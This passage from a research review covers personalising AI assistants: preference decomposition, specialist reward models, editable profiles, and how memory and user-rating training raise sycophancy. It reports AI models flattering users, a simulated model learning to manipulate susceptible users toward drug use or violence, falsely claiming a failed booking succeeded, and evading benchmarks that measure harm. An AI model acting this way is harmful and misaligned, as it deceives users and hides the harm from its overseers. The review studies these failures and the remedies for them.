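where w̄ is the same for everyone and δ_u is the individual's deviation. The manager's earlier weights were (1.5, 0.5) for brevity and formality, and her deputy's were (0.5, 1.5). With shared weights of (1, 1), her deviation is (0.5, −0.5) and the deputy's is (−0.5, 0.5). Setting every deviation to zero leaves a model of shared preferences, and the resulting loss of accuracy measures how much the individual parts contribute.

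On Community Alignment, Reward Basis Decomposition predicted about 67% of choices, compared with 64% for the pretrained reward model it started from. Removing every user's deviation from the shared weights changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, even though the median user had supplied 225 pairs. For new users, fitting a deviation to five choices made predictions 1.2 points worse than using the shared weights. Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable benefit from the deviations on PRISM either.

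Such a result could mean that the method can't detect individual preferences, so the researchers tested it on preferences they had planted. With 60 artificial users, a user's own weights beat another user's by 40 percentage points. When they added opposing preferences for two groups to the real PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore recover strong individual preferences, but it could still miss weak ones or ones that the embeddings represent differently. Movva and colleagues found a small gain from personalising paragraphs and lists in the same Community Alignment dataset, perhaps because they fitted one feature that they already knew varied between people.

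To interpret the shared part, Eldagla and colleagues compared its direction in the reward model's activations with directions for 11 named concepts. For each concept, such as confidence, they had a language model write pairs of texts that differed in it, then averaged the differences in activations to get the direction. The shared part aligned with seven of the concepts more than a random direction would, but only slightly, with cosine similarities of about 0.03 to 0.08.

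The label given to a user's activation direction can also depend on which language model wrote the texts. The researchers gave two models identical instructions for six concepts and compared the resulting directions. The cosine similarity was 0.95 for creativity and 0.76 for confidence, but −0.25 for repetition, which means those two directions were partly opposed. Directions from two halves of one model's texts agreed closely, so random error doesn't explain the differences between models.

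Splitting the weights did not reduce accuracy here. LoRe scored about 61% on the same data, below the pretrained model. Eldagla and colleagues also found that LoRe's released code stored chosen responses as plain text and rejected ones with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen response by its punctuation. Correcting this formatting error cut LoRe's accuracy from about 98% to 59%. According to Eldagla and colleagues, the LoRe team indicated in private correspondence that the error had affected their published figures, which may also weaken LoRe's reported advantage over VPL.

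### Reward models made of specialists

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, make the parts of a reward model readable by training each to specialise. Their model contains several small scoring functions, called experts, and a router that decides how much each expert counts for a given request:

r(x, y) = Σ π_k(x) · r_k(x, y).

Here r_k is expert k's score for response y, and π_k(x) is its weight for request x. With ordinary training, the experts get nearly equal weights and behave much alike. Wang and colleagues add three penalties: one for using many experts on a single request, one for leaving experts unused across many requests, and one for experts ranking responses similarly.

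The first readability test used Reddit questions from four subject areas, without telling the model which area each question came from. Each expert was labelled by the area of the requests it handled most. With the penalties, 84.8% of the experts' 50 strongest test requests came from their labelled areas, compared with 60.8% without them. Each expert also beat the average expert in its own area by 5.6 points, so the labels reflected real differences in skill. The penalties reduced overall accuracy from 72.9% to 70.2%, and from 84.8% to 83.8% on a larger collection of preference data. On that larger collection, five people rated the experts' request patterns as more coherent than those of the other models.

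The researchers also edited the router. In data with 40 attributes, such as clarity and creativity, they found the expert most associated with each attribute and increased its weight. Putting full weight on that expert corrected more than 60% of the wrong predictions and made few correct ones wrong. Randomly chosen experts also changed many predictions, so only part of the effect came from picking the right expert.

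Specialisation made the model easier to adapt. Wang and colleagues adjusted the router with 50 examples of a new preference and left the experts unchanged. Accuracy rose by 25.8 points to 72.1%, while the model without the penalties gained 9.6 points. But these preferences were single attributes, such as humour or scientific rigour. On PersonalLLM, which tests adaptation to users, the gain was only 2.5 points, though the unpenalised model got slightly worse.

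The experts' labels describe requests rather than preferences. One label reads "asks for a summary or extraction of information from a provided text". From this, the manager would learn which expert scores her Friday summaries, but not whether that expert scores bullet points higher.

### Editing a profile and measuring the result

The most direct test of an editable profile comes from recommender systems, where a program can measure the effect of an edit. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (Öncel, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, CCBR, that writes a text profile of each user's taste and makes recommendations from it. One language model describes each film, song or item of clothing in the user's history, and another summarises the descriptions.

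The researchers then had a language model edit the profiles one attribute at a time. For films, it removed every reference to a genre or added a single mention of a new one. They measured the effect as

Δ = (share of the top 20 with the attribute after the edit) − (share before).

If removing "horror" from a profile reduces the number of horror films in the top 20 from six to two, the change in the genre's share, Δ, is −0.2. Removing a genre greatly lowered its share, and adding one usually raised its share, though less reliably. Drama's share was hard to change, probably because half the films in the catalogue are labelled drama and many of those also belong to other genres.

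Changing "enjoys horror" to "dislikes horror" was less successful. The edit didn't consistently reduce the genre's share in the ordinary version of CCBR, which had learned only from profiles of what people like. It worked after the researchers trained a version on profiles that also included dislikes, taken from low film ratings. A user who corrects a profile in plain words could therefore get the wrong result if the system hasn't learned how those words should affect its output.

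The readable profile also made recommendations less accurate. On Öncel and colleagues' main ranking measure, the loss ranged from about 3% to 32%, depending on the dataset and the underlying recommender, though they describe it as not significant. When they tested edits to the profile, they counted only the attribute they had edited. Two LLM judges found that more than 98% of edits to clothing profiles left the rest of the text unchanged, but this doesn't show that the other recommendations stayed appropriate.

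A developer could test a chat assistant in a similar way by changing "bullet points" to "paragraphs" in the manager's persona, generating 20 summaries before and after the edit, and counting how many contain bullets. Comparing the summaries' lengths would show whether the edit had also stopped the assistant from following her preference for short text.

### What people do with the controls

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer from their chat histories. Their tool, the Reflective Layer, linked each inference to the messages behind it so that users could check the evidence. Across 215 inferences, participants reacted with more curiosity than distress, but most were uncomfortable with at least one.

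Some of these inferences were wrong or gave a distorted picture, and participants often wanted to correct or remove them. Others were accurate, but participants wanted to hide them or didn't think the system needed to know. Some participants were happy for the system to make an accurate inference as long as they could restrict who used it, which an edit box alone would not let them do.

In *Promptile*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that lets people make corrections while they work. Promptile searches a user's old prompts for instructions worth reusing, such as "no more than fifty words", and stores them as separate fragments. When the user starts a new request, it suggests relevant fragments, which she can delete, rewrite or move before sending. The fragments appear in the prompt itself, so the user can see which instructions the model will receive.

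Sixteen students used Promptile for one reading task and their own ChatGPT accounts, with memory switched on, for another. They typed an average of 51 characters per task in Promptile and 92 in ChatGPT. Fifteen of the 16 changed at least one of Promptile's suggestions. They deleted unsuitable preferences much more often than they reworded them (1.24 fragments per task against 0.32). They rated Promptile 6.1 out of 7 for letting them change, remove or override a preference, and 5.4 for helping them understand why it had reused one.

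The study was small, and it measured participants' effort and opinions, not whether their edits improved the answers. Promptile also sometimes recorded preferences that users had not expressed. For example, when one participant asked for a summary of the disputes and foreign elements in two legal cases, it recorded a preference for summarising cases separately and in parallel.

Promptile also learns from corrections. If a user often removes a fragment in some situation, it ranks that fragment lower in similar ones. But a deletion can mean that the preference is wrong or only that it doesn't suit this task. One participant edited fragments because "some don't really fit (the current task)."

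## What can go wrong when a system acts on inferred preferences?

Users can correct a stored preference only if they notice that it is wrong, and they are less likely to notice an error that pleases them. If the assistant infers that the manager likes to hear that her plans are sound and praises them accordingly, she has little reason to question the praise. If she thanks the assistant, the system gains more evidence for its guess.

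### How small errors grow

A personalised system infers what a user likes, produces more of it and treats the user's reaction as new evidence. Xu and colleagues describe this closed loop as the way an agent gradually adapts to its user. The loop can correct a wrong guess, but it can also preserve one, because the guess determines which outputs the user sees. Once the assistant sends the manager only bullet points, her acceptance of them doesn't show whether she would now prefer paragraphs. A method such as CIPHER would still treat each summary she leaves unedited as confirmation that she prefers bullet points.

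Repeated training can also turn a slight bias in people's reactions into a strong one. Suppose users prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that corrects them 52.5% of the time, which is a score gap of 0.1 in the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by e^0.1, or about 1.11. After n rounds,

odds of agreeing = starting odds × e^(0.1n).

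An assistant that begins by agreeing in 10% of such cases will agree in 23% after ten rounds, 69% after 30 and 94% after 50. The users' slight preference stays the same, but each round applies it to the result of the last. Real training includes other rewards and limits on how far the model may drift, which slow or stop this growth.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured growth in sycophancy in a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. It defines sycophancy as agreeing with a user when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. During training, an LLM judge scored the model's answers against written criteria for a value such as supportiveness. Another language model wrote the criteria from a prompt that didn't mention sycophancy, but the criteria for social harmony still rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections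 even when the user is factually wrong".

For each of 20 values, the researchers trained one copy of the model to show the value and another to show its opposite. The copies that showed the values were more sycophantic than their opposites by 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps, 1.07 after 250 and 2.95 after 1,000. The effect was still modest when training stopped, with final rates of 39.9% and 36.9%. The researchers had also picked values that a judge was likely to confuse with agreement. For 20 values chosen at random, the difference went in both directions.

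### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment that did not measure the effect of the ratings separately from that of the other changes.

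OpenAI's checks before release relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the training. It tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used ChatGPT. These users seemed to like the new model, as expected if it had learned to please them. Other automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and OpenAI says it was wrong to release the update despite their doubts. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

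The update gave everyone the same model, so it is an example of learning from pooled feedback rather than personalisation. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, offered more personalisation as part of the solution, to give users more control over how ChatGPT behaves. OpenAI had seen stored memories worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that they did so broadly.

### Learning which users to exploit

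Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had shown in simulation that training on user ratings could have much worse results. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training. It talked to simulated users, who rated its replies. Training made well-rated replies more probable and badly rated ones less so, and the updated model then held new conversations. The researchers used about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds:

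| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting a harmful wish | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking with a faulty tool | Not mentioning the error | Claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice about a risky act | The user trying it and having a good experience | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | Agreeing with the user | Endorse even extreme views |

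These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. At first, every simulated user rewarded them, which is unrealistic, particularly for therapy. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of susceptible users and users who gave good ratings to sound advice. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to treat the others properly. It recognised susceptible users from details of their character in the conversation, and learned to do so even when the researchers stopped describing them as gullible.

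The model learned to treat users differently, without being told to, because doing so earned the most reward. In the same way, an assistant would earn the most reward by giving the manager bullet points and her deputy prose.

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. First, they mixed in examples from standard safety datasets, but this had little effect on the therapy model even when they made up 75% of the training data. Second, they used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the model switched to a subtler deception. It stopped falsely claiming success and instead raised doubts about whether the user should travel.

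Standard tests also missed much of the harm. Scores on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks often barely changed, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained therapy model scored the same as the original. Adding safety data improved the scores without removing the behaviour, so a developer who relied on the scores would have wrongly thought the problem was fixed.

Similar behaviour emerged in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. However, the study involved no real users, and the researchers' own prompts determined which replies earned good ratings. The study shows what training can do if some people reward harmful replies, but it did not measure how many people would.

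Bhattacharjee and colleagues later examined three preference datasets and found only a weak general preference for agreement in real people's choices. In Chatbot Arena, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 28% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 20%, with ties in the rest. In Community Alignment, the figures were 16% and 14%. Much of this preference was for agreement with users who were right. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, agreeable answers led by 23 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, while less agreeable answers led slightly in Community Alignment. A model trained on pooled choices could therefore learn a harmful bias from one part of a dataset whose overall average looks harmless.

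### Does memory make assistants more sycophantic?

A stored profile can affect an answer without any further training. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this with real histories from 38 students, who used a chatbot for their ordinary questions for two weeks and sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the person had done anything wrong.

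| Model | Sycophantic answers with no history | Change with full conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For three models, a short profile of the user had a much larger effect than the conversations it was based on. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. Because of how they set up their regression, these effects are for the eight participants who were neither men nor liberals, although the study found no significant differences by gender or politics.

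Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller average effect in 14 models. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a question designed to draw the model into agreement raised sycophancy by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile made little difference, and the effect was weaker when a long conversation separated the user's profile from the question.

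How a system condenses past conversations may matter more than whether it remembers them. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) wrote conversations in which a simulated user expresses a mistaken belief, then asked the model a related question. They counted how often the model switched from a correct answer to the one that fitted the user's mistake. With the full conversation in its prompt, GPT-5.2 switched on 5.7% of moral questions. With memories extracted by commercial systems instead, the rate was 18.1% for Zep, 34.3% for MemOS and 41.2% for Mem0. On science questions, the rate rose only from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%.

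When extracting memories, Mem0 tended to keep the user's beliefs and drop the assistant's objections. Bensal and colleagues consider this extraction step the main cause of sycophancy, but the wording around the memories also contributed. When they put the full conversation in the prompt and labelled it as memories, sycophancy on moral questions was 21.4%, compared with 12.6% under a minimal prompt.

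*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models and reports a far higher figure. The median model gave at least one sycophantic answer in three tries in about 98% of cases. But the cases came from a search for combinations of memories and questions that provoke failure, so the figure shows that memories can cause sycophancy in nearly every model, not that they usually do.

Personalisation does not always make models more sycophantic. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models random user personas with details such as age, education and personality. An LLM judge compared each personalised answer with a generic one, so 50% would mean no difference. When users wanted personal advice, the personalised answer was more accepting of their view of the problem in only 27%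 of comparisons, but more emotionally supportive in 66%. In moral dilemmas, personas made the answers more supportive without changing how the models assigned blame. On factual questions, personas did not systematically increase sycophancy.

In debates, however, the personalised answer was more open to the user's position in 70% of comparisons. Over ten rounds, information about the opponent's persona did not by itself make a model significantly more likely to abandon its position. The odds of abandoning it rose about 2.4-fold when the opponent also used the persona's experiences in its arguments, but this changed the arguments as well as the information the model had about the opponent.

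The personas that Kelley and Riedl gave the models had no particular connection to the question, whereas the memories in *Recalling Too Well* contained the belief that the question tested. A stored opinion about the subject of the question seems much riskier than a general description of the person.

### Traits the user never disclosed

Behaviour can reveal more than a user meant to share. Chang and colleagues could partly predict which answer people preferred from how they moved the mouse, and ordinary messages can reveal more sensitive information. Jain and colleagues asked two models to guess students' political views from two weeks of the students' conversations. The students rated the guess at least somewhat accurate in 45% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4 and 71% for GPT 4.1 Mini. Some students had probably discussed politics openly, and part of the accuracy may be luck, since the study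 included no guesses made without the conversations for comparison. When a model guessed well, its explanations of political topics moved closer to the student's views, by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

Information that a user shared willingly can also turn up in the wrong setting. If the manager once asked about her insomnia, she wouldn't want it mentioned in a report for her team. In *PersistBench*, irrelevant memories affected the median model's answers in 53% of the cases designed to test this. The rate was 4% for GPT-5.2 and 91% for a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B. Memories of education and upbringing often affected answers about health. These cases were also chosen to be difficult. They involve only the user's own conversations, so the privacy harm comes when the user shares the text without noticing the added information, or when somebody else can see the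 screen.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, covers such inferences. Article 4 defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including preferences and behaviour. A note that the manager "wants short bullet points" falls under this definition if the system links it to her account. Article 6 requires a legal basis for the processing, such as consent or a contract. Article 5 requires the company to collect only the data it needs for a stated purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary.

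Articles 15 to 17 of the GDPR give users the right to see their data, correct errors and, in many circumstances, have the data erased. Article 21 lets them object to profiling that a company justifies by its legitimate interests. Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveal political opinions or religious beliefs, or that concern health, unless the person explicitly consents or another listed exception applies. An assistant that stores a guess about a user's politics could therefore break the law even if the guess improves its answers. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. It is unlikely to cover an assistant's choice to use bullet points.

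### The case for personalisation

Turning personalisation off would avoid some of these harms, but everyone would then get responses suited to the majority, so people who like paragraphs would keep getting lists. This is a bigger problem for someone who needs simple language or has a food allergy, because they would have to say so in every conversation. *PersistBench* includes 100 requests for which a stored memory is useful, and Claude Opus 4.5 used all the relevant memories in 98 of them.

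Memory can also make answers more accurate. When the simulated users in *Recalling Too Well* held correct beliefs, Mem0's memories led the model to correct 87% of its wrong answers to moral questions and 38% of those to science questions. When given the full conversation instead, the model corrected 72% and 40% respectively. The moral figures are rough because the model had initially got few moral questions wrong.

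Giving all users the same default doesn't prevent manipulation either. The susceptible users in Williams and colleagues' experiment all talked to the same model, which identified them from the conversation alone.

### Remedies and their costs

**Limiting what the system learns and uses.** A developer can restrict personalisation to harmless features, such as the use of paragraphs or lists, as Movva and colleagues did, but this gives up most of the possible benefit. Filtering memories by relevance can also discard helpful ones. When Pulipaka and colleagues passed on only memories whose embeddings were close to the request, the strictest setting cut irrelevant use of memories from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. Having a language model choose the memories raised those failures only from 19% to 27%. It cut irrelevant use to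 31% but hardly changed sycophancy, since a user's mistaken opinion about a subject is relevant to a question about it.

Changing how the system records an opinion works better. Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0. The last column gives accuracy on a separate test of how well the model recalls long conversations.

| Version of Mem0 | Sycophancy, moral questions | Sycophancy, science questions | Recall |
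|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| With a warning that memories may be mistaken | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
| Also extracting from the assistant's replies | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
| Replaced by summaries of both sides | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

Summaries worked best, though on moral questions they still caused about twice as much sycophancy as the full conversation. They also could not reconcile new information with old, so they would probably get worse as contradictions built up. Mem0 often recorded the assistant's correction as something the user believed, a side effect of extracting memories from the assistant's replies.

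**Personalisation should not affect accuracy or safety.** The manager's preferences should affect how an assistant tells her that her budget is wrong, but not whether it does. In Kelley and Riedl's moral dilemmas, the models became more supportive without shifting the blame, which suggests that this separation is possible. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) try to enforce it inside the model. A small classifier uses the model's activations to estimate the probability that the user's history is distorting a factual answer. If the probability is high, the method subtracts the history's effect on the activations. Otherwise it makes a smaller adjustment, which can strengthen or weaken the history's influence.

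Across 12 combinations of models and personalisation methods, this method raised accuracy on factual questions from 9–40% to 58–85%. Accuracy on questions that needed the history fell by at most 3.6 points. The starting scores were probably so low because the questions were paired with misleading histories, so they don't show how often personalisation causes factual errors in normal use. In a simulation with small language models as students, those taught by a personalised model answered 10.5% less accurately than those taught by an ordinary one, and the method recovered most of the loss. Like UPSHIFT, it needs access to the model's activations. It also addresses factual accuracy rather than safety, and the failed attempts to fix the therapy model suggest that adding safety examples to the training data isn't enough when user ratings reward harmful responses.

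A system can ask the user what they prefer. CLIPR chose the preferred option far more often with targeted questions than with open-ended ones. The user's response to a correction also matters. In *Recalling Too Well*, Mem0's sycophancy on moral questions was 6.9% when the simulated user accepted the assistant's correction and 42.1% when the user did not. But asking the user doesn't work for checking facts. If the manager wrongly believes that her budget adds up, she will say that it does when asked.

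**Expiry and deletion.** None of these studies tested an expiry date for preferences. The closest evidence is from Sun and colleagues, who found that factual accuracy fell steadily as they gave models more of a user's history. This supports keeping less, but it doesn't show that the oldest records do the most harm. If tastes in format are more stable than interests, as Xu and colleagues suggest, a single time limit would delete "bullet points" too soon or keep "leave out staffing" too long. Deletion is simple when the preference is a line of text that nothing else depends on. If the system has also used the manager's edits to train a reward model, deleting the edits doesn't remove their effect on that model until the developer retrains it.
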